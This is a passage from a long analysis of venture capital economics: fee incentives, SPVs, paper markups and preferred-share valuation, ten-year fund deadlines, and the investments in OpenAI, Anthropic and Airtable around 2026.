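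### The pressure to invest

A fund usually has about five years to make its investments. Kaplan and Schoar note that a GP typically starts raising the next fund after using up a substantial part of the current one. The GP can therefore increase its fees by investing faster, even if the funds stay the same size.

If a firm raises a $5 billion fund every five years on the terms above, it always has one fund paying the full fee and one paying the reduced fee, and collects $150 million a year. If it invests twice as fast and raises a fund every two and a half years, it has two of each and collects $300 million a year. Menlo announced its last two sets of funds 31 months apart, so on the same terms it would now be collecting full fees on both, or about $87 million a year.

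Recent funds have invested quickly. By the end of March 2026, the 2025 funds in Carta's data had already used about 35% of their money. Even a fund that started on the first day of 2025 would have used only 25% if it had invested at a steady pace over five years. Investing quickly does not necessarily mean investing carelessly. Brown and colleagues found below-average returns at firms that raised their next fund very soon, but after they controlled for other differences between firms, shorter gaps between funds were associated with better performance. Successful firms can raise money sooner, so it is hard to tell whether shorter gaps lead to better performance or result from it.

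Large AI rounds make it much easier to invest a big fund. After fees of 15%, Andreessen Horowitz's growth fund would have about $5.7 billion to invest. Investing it $20 million at a time would take almost 290 investments, and partners would have to find and examine every company. Six investments of just under $1 billion would use the same amount. Garfinkle reports that investors put $274.2 billion into late-stage start-ups in the first five months of 2026, and that four rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 86.4% of it. Much of that money came from technology companies, but a single round could also take billions from a venture fund.

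### Extra capacity through SPVs

A firm can invest more by raising special purpose vehicles (SPVs). Menlo raised $750 million for its Anthropic SPV, more than half of what it had raised for all its new funds in November 2023.

An SPV can also increase the carry on the same investments. Suppose a GP charges 20% carry, gains $500 million on one company and loses $300 million on the others. If one fund holds them all, the profit is $200 million and the carry is $40 million. If an SPV with the same carry rate holds the successful company, the GP earns $100 million, because the main fund's losses do not reduce the SPV's profit. LPs who invested equally in both would pay $60 million more for the same results.

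SPVs also benefit LPs, who know which company they are buying into and can decline to invest, whereas LPs in an ordinary fund commit their money in advance. An SPV also has little reason to hold idle cash. LPs can negotiate lower fees or carry in return for putting so much money into a single company, so the extra $60 million is not inevitable.

### The case for large funds

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues on its website that venture firms have grown because founders now build much bigger companies, keep them private for longer and expect more help from investors. Frontier labs fit this description well. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 was 650 times the size of a $100 million fund. A fund that small could not have supplied a meaningful part of the round or kept its share of the company from shrinking.

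This explains growth funds and SPVs better than it explains other large funds. Andreessen Horowitz also raised $1.7 billion for applications, $1.7 billion for infrastructure and $700 million for biology and health, areas where many companies need far less money than an AI lab. The labs can also raise money from sources other than large venture funds. OpenAI, for example, relies on Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

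LPs can also refuse to back managers who return too little. Kaplan and Schoar found that better performers were more likely to raise another fund, and the collapse in fundraising after 2022 shows that LPs do withhold money. *Andreessen Horowitz DPI Numbers Show Pre-2015 Vintages & Crypto Driving Returns* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2025) reports that the firm had returned more than $25 billion to its LPs by October 2025. But as the title indicates, most of the strong cash returns came from its older funds and its cryptocurrency investments, so those returns are weak evidence about the much larger funds it raised later.

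The penalty for poor results also comes slowly. A firm that raises a fund every two and a half years will have raised three more before the first reaches its tenth year. If each is a $5 billion fund, the LPs will by then have agreed to pay another $2.25 billion in fees, so the managers can become very rich even if they later lose their investors.

### Separating fee-seeking from opportunity

Rapid growth doesn't show whether a GP has found more good companies or only wants more fees, since it would want a larger fund in either case. It is more informative to look at what a firm does when growth stops being profitable for its LPs. Kaplan and Schoar note that in the early 2000s many leading venture firms gave back large parts of the money their LPs had committed, probably to protect their reputations. A GP that cared only about fees would have kept it. Lower fee rates on larger funds, or another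 arrangement like the 2016 standby fund, would also suggest that a firm was raising money mainly to invest it.

Researchers could also look at when a firm invests. If its investments cluster just before it raises its next fund, and these do worse than its others, the wish for a new fund is probably affecting its choices. To check this, researchers would need the date, price and final cash return of each investment, including those that failed.

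The best test of whether a fund has grown too large for its LPs is whether the last few billion dollars earn less, after fees and carry, than the LPs could have made elsewhere at similar risk. A lower multiple does not prove that they do. Spark's later, more expensive purchases of Anthropic shares still made its LPs a great deal of money on paper. The answer depends on everything the large funds bought, not just Anthropic, which is the most successful case. Funds raised in 2026 may not finish selling their stakes until the second half of the 2030s.

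## Paper gains and fundraising, from Airtable to Thrive Capital

In December 2021, investors paid $735 million for new shares in Airtable, which makes database and spreadsheet software, at a post-money valuation of $11.7 billion. In August 2026, Airtable agreed to sell itself to the Italian company Bending Spoons for $1.285 billion, a price that excludes Airtable's cash. With the cash included, the shares are worth about $2.25 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Airtable. That is 81% less than the 2021 valuation, which also included cash.

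Airtable's yearly subscription revenue had tripled in the meantime, from about $156 million at the time of the 2021 round to $480 million in June 2026, according to SaaStr, a publication for software founders. Investors valued the company at 75 times that revenue in 2021, and Bending Spoons valued it at less than five times, a drop of more than 90% in the price per dollar of revenue.

Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm better known for backing OpenAI, was among the firms that led Airtable's last few rounds, The Information reports. UTIMCO, which manages the endowments of the University of Texas and Texas A&M systems, invests in several of Thrive's recent funds and discloses their returns. Renbarger (2026), in *VC RETURNS REVEALED*, reports that Thrive's main 2022 fund had an IRR of just over 126% by the end of November 2025. The IRR of Notable Capital's main 2023 fund, which owns shares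 in Anthropic, rose from −48% to 96% in a single year. Renbarger cautions that the figures for young funds like these mostly reflect markups, and the LPs had received little of these gains in cash.

### How a markup arises

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 10% of a company. Two years later, a new investor pays $50 million for new shares that make up 5% of the company, so the post-money valuation is $1 billion. The first fund's stake falls to 9.5%, and the GP records it at $95 million. The $50 million goes to the company, and the fund has received no cash.

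One such round can greatly increase a fund's paper returns. Suppose the LPs have paid in $60 million, of which $10 million went to fees and $50 million bought stakes in five companies at $10 million each. With every stake recorded at cost, TVPI is 0.83. After the new round, the stakes are worth $135 million on paper. The GP would earn $15 million of that as carry, leaving the LPs with $120 million, so TVPI rises to 2.0 while DPI remains zero.

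The effect on IRR is larger still when a fund is young. If the LPs paid in all their money one year ago, the markup lifts the IRR from −17% to 100%. If the fund then holds that value for nine more years and pays it out, the IRR falls to 7.2%. A triple-digit IRR in a fund's third or fourth year mostly means some of its companies rose in price quickly.

### Who sets the value

US accounting rules require venture funds to record their stakes at fair value, meaning the price the fund would receive in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Listed shares are recorded at their market price. The GP estimates the value of stakes in private companies, usually every quarter, and an auditor checks the fund's accounts once a year. Most LPs use the GP's figure in their own accounts.

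GPs usually start a valuation from the latest funding round, but under accounting guidance they should adjust for differences between the new shares and their own, and for anything that has changed since. These adjustments depend heavily on judgment when a company goes years without raising money. Airtable raised no further round after 2021. SaaStr reports that employees sold shares at about $55 in early 2025, compared with $187.28 in the last round. A GP could reasonably have argued that its own shares were worth more than $55 because they came with protections that the employees' shares lacked, but how much more was a matter of opinion. The firms that held Airtable may well have written it down long before the sale, in which case their LPs already knew about much of the loss.

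A new funding round is better evidence of a company's value than a GP's opinion, because an investor has paid money at that price. It is weaker evidence when the investor already owns a large stake. Fortune (2023) reports that Thrive invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion, then led a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion in October 2023. At the later valuation, Thrive's first investment was worth about $385 million.

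An investor in that position can gain from paying a high price. Suppose a firm holds a $400 million stake and pays $110 million for more shares that are worth $100 million. It loses $10 million on the purchase, but it can now record its old stake at $440 million. There is no sign that Thrive did this with OpenAI. Outside investors later bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion, so the price Thrive paid in 2023 now looks low.

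Some AI start-ups now sell shares at two prices almost at once. In March, Starcloud, which plans data centers in space, announced a $170 million round that valued it at $1.1 billion. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part at a $250 million valuation, and the other investors paid more than four times that price a few days later. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, written by a lawyer who works on such deals, cites 20 of them in Carta's data. Investors accept the higher price partly because a well-known lead investor makes the company more attractive. But if the first investor records its shares at the second price, it reports a fourfold gain within days, even though the company has done almost nothing in that time except raise money. A careful auditor would probably treat both parts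 as one deal and ask for a price between the two.

### Why the headline valuation can be too high

Post-money valuation values every share at the newest price, which is often wrong. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which commonly let them recover their money before holders of common shares, such as founders and employees, receive anything. The newest investors sometimes also negotiate better terms than earlier ones.

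In the example above, suppose the new investor can take back its $50 million first in any sale, and the company is equally likely to sell for $1 billion or $100 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor's 5% is worth $50 million. If it sells for $100 million, the investor takes the first $50 million. The investor gets its money back either way, so $50 million is a fair price for its shares if we ignore the wait. But the company is worth only $550 million on average, not $1 billion.

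The first fund receives $95 million in the good case. In the bad case, assuming it has no such protection itself, it gets a tenth of the remaining $50 million, or $5 million. The average is $50 million, a little over half the recorded value.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured this effect for 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from the companies' legal filings and modeled what each class would receive at different exit values. From this they worked out what the whole company had to be worth for the newest investors to have paid a fair price. Reported valuations were 48% above that figure on average, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. On this measure, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

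Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return in a stock market listing, 24% had let them veto a listing at a low price, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other shareholders. Stanford GSB (2017), the business school where Strebulaev teaches, described an earlier version of the study that had a similar result with a smaller sample, in which 53 of 116 companies lost their unicorn status.

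Airtable shows how much the protections can be worth. The investors in its last round bought about 6% of the company, and a proportional share of the $2.25 billion would be roughly $141 million. SaaStr estimates that they will instead get back the full $735 million they invested. Common shareholders would receive $18 to $25 a share, at least 87% less than the 2021 price. These estimates assume standard terms that Airtable has not confirmed. If they are right, the investors who set the $11.7 billion valuation would lose only five years of possible returns, while employees who had counted on that valuation would lose most of their paper wealth. Thrive, which had invested earlier at a lower price, would roughly get its money back but lose its 2021 markup.

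Gornall and Strebulaev's method corrects only for differences between shares. It assumes that the newest investors paid a sensible price, so it doesn't show whether the whole market is overpaying. A 48% overstatement would explain a fall of about a third, but Airtable fell by 81%. The overstatement tends to disappear when a company does very well, because preferred shares normally convert into common shares when a company goes public. It therefore matters most for companies with middling results and least for the winners that produce most of a fund's return.

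### Reported values around fundraising

GPs earn no carry on a markup, but a markup can help them raise another fund, which pays them fees in cash. A GP with weak results therefore has a reason to make the current fund look good while LPs are deciding whether to invest in the next one. Three studies looked for signs that GPs do this.

*Interim fund performance and fundraising in private equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2017) found that a fund's reported performance strongly affects whether its GP can raise another fund. The effect was greatest for GPs without an established reputation, and for results backed by exits. GPs tended to raise money when their reported performance was at its peak. Among lesser-known GPs with few exits, performance slipped after fundraising ended, which suggests that some of their valuations had been too generous.

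A peak at fundraising time can occur without manipulation. GPs have good reason to raise a fund just after their best company has raised money at a high price, and an unusually good year is often followed by an ordinary one. The later decline among GPs with few exits is more suspicious, since those GPs relied most on their own estimates.

Delaying bad news may be easier for a GP than exaggerating good news. In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* (2018), Chakraborty and Ewens found that venture firms wrote off roughly twice as many investments after raising a new fund as before. In the example fund, writing off two of the unchanged $10 million stakes would reduce TVPI from 2.0 to 1.73. A GP who waits six months to write off those failed companies can raise the next fund on the higher figure without inflating the value of the successful ones.

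In *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) also found that some poor performers inflated their returns while raising money. But those managers were less likely to raise another fund, so LPs seem to see through the inflation on average. The best funds probably reported values that were too low, perhaps because a successful GP gains little from a higher figure and would rather not have to reduce it later.

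The three studies agree that some managers make their results look better than they are, and disagree mainly about whether it works. The disagreement may come partly from what LPs can observe. They can compare a GP's valuation of a company with the latest round, or with the value another fund reports for the same shares. They find it much harder to tell that a company is about to fail if the GP hasn't told them. Barber and Yasuda's finding that exits count for more also suggests that LPs treat unsold gains with some caution. Even if LPs are skeptical on average, a GP may still raise a fund from the few who are not.

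Some LPs may also prefer not to examine a fund's valuations too closely, because the staff who chose the fund have to report its results to their own board, and a generous valuation makes their decision look better.

None of this makes Thrive or Notable likely offenders. Both have long records, and outside investors have repeatedly paid higher prices for stakes in the AI labs they back. Airtable's investors didn't invent its 2021 valuation either, since other firms invested hundreds of millions of dollars at that valuation. An honest markup can still disappear if valuations fall before the fund sells.

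### From one markup to the next fund

Thrive raised more than $10 billion in early 2026. Proskauer (2026), its law firm, says that $1 billion is for young companies and $9 billion for larger ones. On the terms used in the previous section, Thrive would collect $200 million a year in fees on the new money at first and a total of $1.5 billion over ten years. It would not have to return those fees if OpenAI's value fell.

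Thrive appears to have shown prospective LPs both kinds of result. *Thrive Netted 2.4x DPI from 2016 Fund* (Newcomer, 2026) reports on a presentation Newcomer obtained, which the firm seems to have used for the fundraising and which gives TVPI and DPI figures for its funds as of June 2025. The 2016 fund had already paid its LPs 2.4 times their money. Prospective LPs therefore had good evidence that Thrive could turn stakes into cash, although that fund was raised years before Thrive invested in OpenAI.

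The newer gains are mostly still on paper. In August 2026, Thrive sent its LPs a letter that valued one of its funds at about $3.7 billion, largely because of OpenAI and SpaceX. Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*, writes that almost none of that value had been turned into cash. After buying OpenAI shares at valuations of $29 billion and $86 billion, Thrive committed about $1 billion more in rounds at $150 billion and $285 billion.

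These events can reinforce one another. A new round raises the recorded value of an older fund, which helps the GP raise a larger one. The larger fund has to make big investments and can put money into the same company's next round at a higher price, which raises the older fund's value again. Each step can be sensible, and if the company is growing as fast as its price, LPs in both funds may do well. But the newer fund's LPs pay the higher price, and the older fund's gain still depends on what a buyer eventually pays for its shares.

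The cycle stops when the next buyer has no existing stake whose value it wants to protect. Bending Spoons had no reason to care what investors had paid for Airtable in 2021. According to Stanciuc, Thrive is now selling part of its OpenAI stake, which gives its LPs cash and tests the price with buyers who have to put up their own money.

The cycle also favors companies that keep raising money. A company usually gets a higher price by growing quickly, and a GP who plans to start raising a fund next year would like that price set before then. In late 2024 Airtable stopped spending more than it earned, and it was growing by about 20% a year. It didn't need another round, so its investors had no new price to show their LPs. A frontier lab that delays a major model may also delay its next round and the resulting markups. Its investors therefore have a financial reason to prefer speed, though they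 may never act on it and also stand to lose from an accident.

### What Anthropic's listing confirmed

Defenders of high valuations can point to Anthropic, whose listing price was above its last private one. Even excluding the new money raised in the listing, the company was worth about $1 trillion at that price, compared with $965 billion in May. Public investors with no earlier stake in Anthropic paid that price, so the high valuation was not just a matter of venture firms agreeing with one another.

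The listing also makes the returns that UTIMCO disclosed look modest. Anthropic's valuation had roughly tripled between Notable's investment and September 2025, and Notable's stake is now worth about 15 times its cost. At today's share price, an LP would have been wrong to dismiss the Anthropic portion of the fund's 96% IRR as hype.

The same test is not available for most companies. In *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026), PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng says that the stock market is still closed to nearly all start-ups outside a small group such as SpaceX and Anthropic. Without the very largest listings, exits in 2026 were worth no more than in the lean years since the pandemic. Companies that sell themselves instead often accept much lower prices, as Airtable and the software company Miro did. Zheng expects recent funds to perform worse than their current markups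 imply.

The companies that list are therefore a poor guide to the rest, because those whose private prices were too high have a strong reason to stay private. Even after a listing, a fund that can't sell right away can end up with a very different return from the one it recorded that day. By mid-November, shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had fallen about 45% since their first day of trading and those in the design software company Figma about 42%, while shares in the cloud company CoreWeave had risen about 52%.

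### How much remains unsold

Much of the recent improvement in fund performance is still on paper, according to Carta's data. The median TVPI of the 2017 to 2020 vintages fell as start-up valuations dropped after the boom of the early 2020s. It has now risen for six quarters in a row, which Carta attributes to higher valuations, but payouts have lagged well behind.

According to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026), just over half of 2020 funds had paid their LPs anything by the end of 2025. The share was about a third for 2021 funds and just under a quarter for 2022 and 2023 funds. Carta's next report puts the 2020 figure at less than half, but the earlier figure is probably right. The later report also gives a median DPI slightly above zero for the 2020 vintage, which is possible only if at least half of the funds have paid something.

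Low payouts are normal for a fund from 2022 or 2023 but more worrying for 2019 funds, which are in the second half of their lives. The table shows how far the value of the LPs' unsold stakes in 2019 funds could fall before the LPs lost money, based on TVPI at the end of 2025 and assuming the fund has paid out nothing so far.

| Position among 2019 funds | TVPI | Fall that would erase the gain |
|---|---|---|
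| 25th percentile | 1.02 | 2% |
| Median | 1.33 | 25% |
| 75th percentile | 1.9 | 47% |
| 90th percentile | 3.01 | 67% |

The best funds have probably already paid out some money, which makes them safer than the table implies. Few funds would have all their companies fall in value as far as Airtable did, but a typical 2019 fund would lose its whole gain if its stakes sold for a quarter less than their recorded value.

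## Fund lifetimes and OpenAI's deadlines

A fund that started in 2019 is normally supposed to sell all its stakes by about 2029, whatever they are worth by then. Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea (2005), in *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon*, point out that most LPs are institutions that could wait longer. LPs set a deadline because they can't easily tell how the companies are doing, and without one a GP could keep their money indefinitely.

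The deadline is somewhat flexible. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, found that 24 fund prospectuses allowed two one-year extensions on average, mostly with the consent of a majority of LPs. Practitioners told him that after the extensions run out, LPs tend to let the GP keep selling the fund's holdings but cut the management fee or stop paying it.

A GP makes most new investments in the first five years and keeps some money for later rounds in the same companies. If a fund starts in January 2026, a company it backs that month has ten years to reach an exit, while one it backs in January 2031, at the start of year six, has five years, or seven with two one-year extensions. The GP therefore has a reason to choose a more mature company in year six, or to push a young one to grow faster.

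Barrot's data cover 3,435 North American venture funds raised between 1980 and 2010.

| By the end of the fund's | First investments made | Exits completed |
|---|---|---|
| Third year | 66% | 17% |
| Sixth year | 91% | 51% |
| Tenth year | 98% | 84% |
| Twelfth year | 99% | 92% |

About one exit in six came after a fund's tenth year. The true share is probably higher, because the data end in 2010, before funds raised in the previous decade had reached that point. Among investments that ended in a listing or a sale, those made in a fund's first three years lasted 58 months on average, only slightly longer than the 53 months for later ones.

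### How age changes what funds do

Barrot compared 46,673 first investments, including some made by the same fund at different ages. Companies chosen in a fund's fourth year were 8% to 16% older than those chosen in its first year, or roughly three to six months older for a typical company. Older funds were also more likely to choose companies that had already applied for a patent. After the investment, companies backed by funds in their first three years filed about half a patent more per year than companies backed by older funds. Patenting at the companies backed by younger funds was already growing faster before the investment, so much of the gap probably reflects which companies the funds chose.

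The best evidence that the deadline causes this comes from investors without one. Barrot ran the same test on 4,923 investments by corporate investors and evergreen funds, which reinvest their proceeds and have no fixed end. These investors' age had almost no effect on the age of the companies they chose. The published version, Barrot (2017), adds that managers whose early investments had done well later chose less innovative companies, possibly because they had carry to protect by then.

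Kandel and colleagues modeled what happens to companies a fund already owns. Halfway through, the GP learns whether a company is good and how long it will take, but outside buyers don't. When the fund closes, it has to sell its unfinished companies to those buyers.

Suppose a good but slow company will eventually be worth $100 million, a bad one will be worth nothing, and buyers who can't tell them apart pay $50 million for either. Each needs another $20 million from the fund. If the fund is profitable, the GP can keep the bad company alive, sell it, and earn 20% of the $30 million gain, or $6 million. Selling the good company early also earns the GP $6 million, although the GP would earn $16 million if the fund could wait. If the good company needs a lot of the GP's time, $6 million may not be enough, and the GP may neglect the company.

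In the 2005 version, these choices waste 10% to 25% of the value the fund could have created. The researchers calculated that range from parameter values they considered reasonable, not from measured losses. *VC Funds*, the published version (Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea, 2011), also predicts that GPs keep bad companies going and may give up on good but slow ones.

Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025), in *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, studied 1,043 Israeli start-ups that each raised their first money from a single venture fund. Comparing investments by the same fund, they found that each extra year of fund age lowered the chance of a listing or sale by up to 5 percentage points, from an average of 23.5%, and cut the number of further investments from that fund by 27%. Less complete US data showed effects in the same direction.

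By contrast, Barrot found that a fund about three years older was 2.4 percentage points more likely to reach an exit. The two results are compatible because Barrot's older funds could switch to mature companies that were easier to sell, while Haran Rosen and colleagues looked only at very young companies. An ageing fund can improve its odds of an exit by avoiding young companies, but a young company that takes its money may get less time and support.

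Venture firms can also feel pressure to hurry because they need to raise their next fund. Paul Gompers tested this in *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996), using 433 stock market listings of venture-backed companies. Companies backed by young venture firms were about two years younger when they listed than those backed by established firms, and their investors had spent about 14 months less on their boards. Their shares also rose more on the first day, by roughly 14% compared with 7%, so the existing owners gave up more by selling cheaply. Gompers argued that young firms accept this cost because a listing helps them raise money. That motive should be weaker for the established firms behind the frontier labs.

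### Where OpenAI's deadlines came from

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, in a round led by Thrive. According to news reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive the year before. The company also capped what investors could earn, and they presumably put the deadline in the contract because they wanted ordinary shares with no cap. Fund age can't explain a two-year deadline, because a fund that started in 2024 would normally last until 2034.

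SoftBank set a tighter condition in 2025. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank is a listed company and does not depend on a ten-year fund. The contract again set the deadline, and OpenAI's need for cash made the deadline hard to ignore.

OpenAI completed the conversion in late October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept control. The 2024 investors could not have reclaimed their money for almost another year, but SoftBank's deadline was only two months away. SoftBank's condition is therefore more likely to have affected the timing. OpenAI had other reasons to finish, since ordinary shares would make it easier to raise money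 and eventually go public. It also had to negotiate with Microsoft and two state attorneys general, so it did not control the date alone.

The next deadline, a stock market listing, was flexible. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* that OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027. The following month Altman said it would be "ill-advised" to list in 2026. The two statements are consistent, although Wheatley describes Altman's as backtracking.

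OpenAI looked for private money instead. In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). By the end of the month, it wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). In October, the expected valuation was $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round and Coatue likely to join. By November 12, OpenAI had raised $15 billion at that valuation (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026), half the minimum it had sought in September.

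Fund age seems to have played little part here too. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and a fund that started that year would normally run until 2029. If ageing funds had been in control, they would also have had reason to push for the listing rather than accept a delay.

OpenAI's bills are a better explanation. In April, Rolfes's PitchBook analysis *OpenAI* (2026) put the company's commitments for chips and computing power at more than $1.15 trillion. The contracts he lists add up to $1.25 trillion, apparently because one with Amazon had recently grown by $100 billion. Oracle alone is due $60 billion a year from 2027. *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, a Free Press Journal summary of a Reuters report, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion by the autumn. The full $30 billion round would cover six months of payments to Oracle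 at the 2027 rate.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not desperate. It had raised $122 billion in March, the Emirati investors reportedly approached it first, and Wheatley reports that the round was presented as "opportunistic". Another reason for the hurry, according to Free Press Journal, was that OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic's listing, when investors could compare the two companies directly. OpenAI would have felt that pressure from a competitor even if all its investors had been willing to wait for decades.

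Most of Amazon's promised investment depends on a listing or a technological milestone, so a later listing could also delay that money. Rolfes argued that OpenAI could not safely list until it had shown several more quarters of good results. OpenAI therefore needs the money a listing would bring but has reason to wait, and private rounds help it raise money in the meantime.

### Ways to wait longer

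An evergreen fund has no fixed end date. Sequoia, which later backed Anthropic, announced in 2021 that it would move to an open-ended main fund that could keep shares long after a company listed. LPs in such a fund need another way to get their money out, usually by requesting it at set times. If many ask at once, the GP may still have to sell shares to pay them.

Staff share sales relieve pressure from employees, who may want the company to list, or may leave, if they hold valuable shares they can't sell. In 2023, Thrive led a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares, which gave those employees cash without a listing. The company receives no money from such a sale, and an ageing fund benefits only if investors are allowed to sell too.

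A continuation fund lets a GP keep a company after the original fund has to close. Suppose a fund in its eleventh year holds a stake worth $100 million. The GP raises $70 million from new investors and sets up a second fund to buy the stake. LPs who want cash take the $70 million, and the others swap their $30 million for a share of the new fund. The company gets several more years before it has to be sold. But the GP is both seller and buyer, and may earn carry on the sale and again on later gains. A low price would help the new investors at the expense of the LPs who leave. Kandel and colleagues note that fund contracts often ban or restrict sales to a firm's later funds, so a GP will usually need the LPs to agree.

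Investors can wait to sell much more easily after a company lists, because a GP can close the fund on time by giving the listed shares to the LPs, who then decide when to sell. The Information reports that Anthropic's venture investors were holding their shares after its listing. This is only weak evidence of patience so far, because existing shareholders commonly agree not to sell for several months after a listing. But it shows that a listing need not lead to a quick sale, and that a GP who wants an exit to meet its fund's deadline may still want to own the company.

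### Labs and smaller start-ups

The ten-year limit currently puts little pressure on the frontier labs. Most venture money reached them in 2023 or later, from funds that can normally wait into the 2030s. A fund that has to sell sooner can also find buyers, as Thrive is doing with part of its OpenAI stake. The problem in Kandel and colleagues' model is much smaller for these companies, because many investors have studied them and recent funding rounds give buyers a reference price. OpenAI's computing contracts put more pressure on it than its investors' fund deadlines do, because having to pay one supplier $60 billion a year gives it a strong reason to release products on schedule.

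A small AI company in an older fund is in a weaker position. Suppose a 2017 fund invested in it in 2022, in year six. The fund's ten-year term ends in late 2026, and two extensions would take it to 2028. The company is probably too small to list. Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Garfinkle that most companies that listed in 2026 were in health care, and that the technology companies LPs rely on for cash were largely absent. Another company could still buy it, but a buyer who knows the fund is running out of time can offer less.

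High valuations don't solve this problem. Start-ups now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time but use 74% more capital, according to PitchBook. Investors who pay those prices need a larger exit to make a profit. Barrot found that fund age mattered more when companies were taking longer to reach an exit, so older funds may now be especially reluctant to back young AI companies. The effect may be worse for companies that need a lot of computing power, because in the Israeli data, extra years with a fund helped start-ups most in capital-intensive industries.

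Experienced founders seem to take this into account. About 32% of the founders in Haran Rosen and colleagues' sample had started a company before, and each extra year of a fund's age made it about 8 percentage points less likely that the founder it backed had done so.

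## Was Sequoia following the crowd into Anthropic?

Sequoia Capital knew Anthropic long before it invested. In March 2023 the firm held a private AI summit in San Francisco for about 100 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Information. Anthropic was then valued at about $4.1 billion. Sequoia passed on the company at lower valuations, first invested in February 2026 at $380 billion, and co-led the round at $965 billion in May.

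Sequoia changed its leaders in November 2025. Its former head, Roelof Botha, had avoided Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture money in a few highly valued start-ups, according to The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Clark's *Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change* (2025) reported that his successors, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, planned to focus more deeply on AI. They have since halved the number of general partners and wound down Botha's open-ended fund, according to Colliander's *Sequoia halverar antalet partners* (2026).

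Botha explained his doubts about the venture industry in an interview with Fortune (2024). If investors put $250 billion a year into start-ups and want to triple their money, they need $750 billion back. If they own three quarters of the companies, those companies must be worth $1 trillion at exit, which means 100 exits of $10 billion every year. Botha thought that only 20 to 30 companies a year really mattered. Anthropic alone was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed, which exceeds the total exit value his calculation required for a year.

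Botha did not object to AI labs in general. Sequoia put roughly $20 million into OpenAI in 2021 and later offered $1 billion at a valuation of $260 billion, but got only a fraction of the shares it wanted, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Roelof Botha ousted by senior partners in internal revolt* (2025). TBPN Digest guesses that Botha wanted bigger bets on the labs than Lin and Grady did, but that is hard to reconcile with what Lin and Grady did next. The article mentions complaints about Botha's management style as well as his AI strategy, so missing Anthropic may have had little to do with his departure.

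The new leaders started fairly small, with a February purchase of probably about $500 million. VCCircle puts Sequoia's total investment before the listing at $3 billion, and $2.5 billion of that came in May, after the partners had discussed adding $1 billion, according to TMTPost's *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资，决定向Anthropic追加投资25亿美元*. TMTPost's *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元* gives Sequoia's stake as about 1%. At the February and May valuations, $3 billion would have bought only about 0.4%, so either the stake is smaller than reported or Sequoia got some shares another way.

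### Owning rival labs

Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, partly because an investor on one company's board learns plans that could help the other. Sequoia once gave up an investment to respect this custom. Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020) describes how Sequoia led a $35 million round for Finix, a payments company, in early 2020, then decided the deal conflicted with its older investment in Stripe. Finix says Sequoia gave back its shares, board seat and right to company information, and let Finix keep the money.

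Sequoia bought into Anthropic when it already held shares in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was also preparing to buy Anthropic shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares investing in rival AI companies to buying an index fund.

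The size of the rounds helps explain the change. The Decoder reports that a person familiar with Sequoia described the February deal as closer to an ordinary share purchase than a traditional venture investment. A small stake also doesn't necessarily come with a board seat, and Spark's Yasmin Razavi is the only investor on Anthropic's board. A firm with stakes in several labs gains less when one overtakes another, so it has less reason to push any of them to win a race, though it still gains when they all grow quickly.

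### What could have changed Sequoia's mind

If Sequoia was learning from Anthropic's growing revenue, it should have bought after new evidence arrived, whoever else was buying, and bought more as the evidence improved. If it was copying other investors' judgment, it should have given their purchases more weight than Anthropic's accounts, and might have bought despite its own doubts. If its partners feared for their reputations, they would have worried most about missing a company that competitors owned, and would have wanted at least a small stake in every likely winner, even at a price they disliked.

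The revenue figures support the view that Sequoia was learning about Anthropic rather than following the crowd. The table's annualised revenue figures, which scale up recent sales to a full year, come from VCCircle, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) and Anthropic.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
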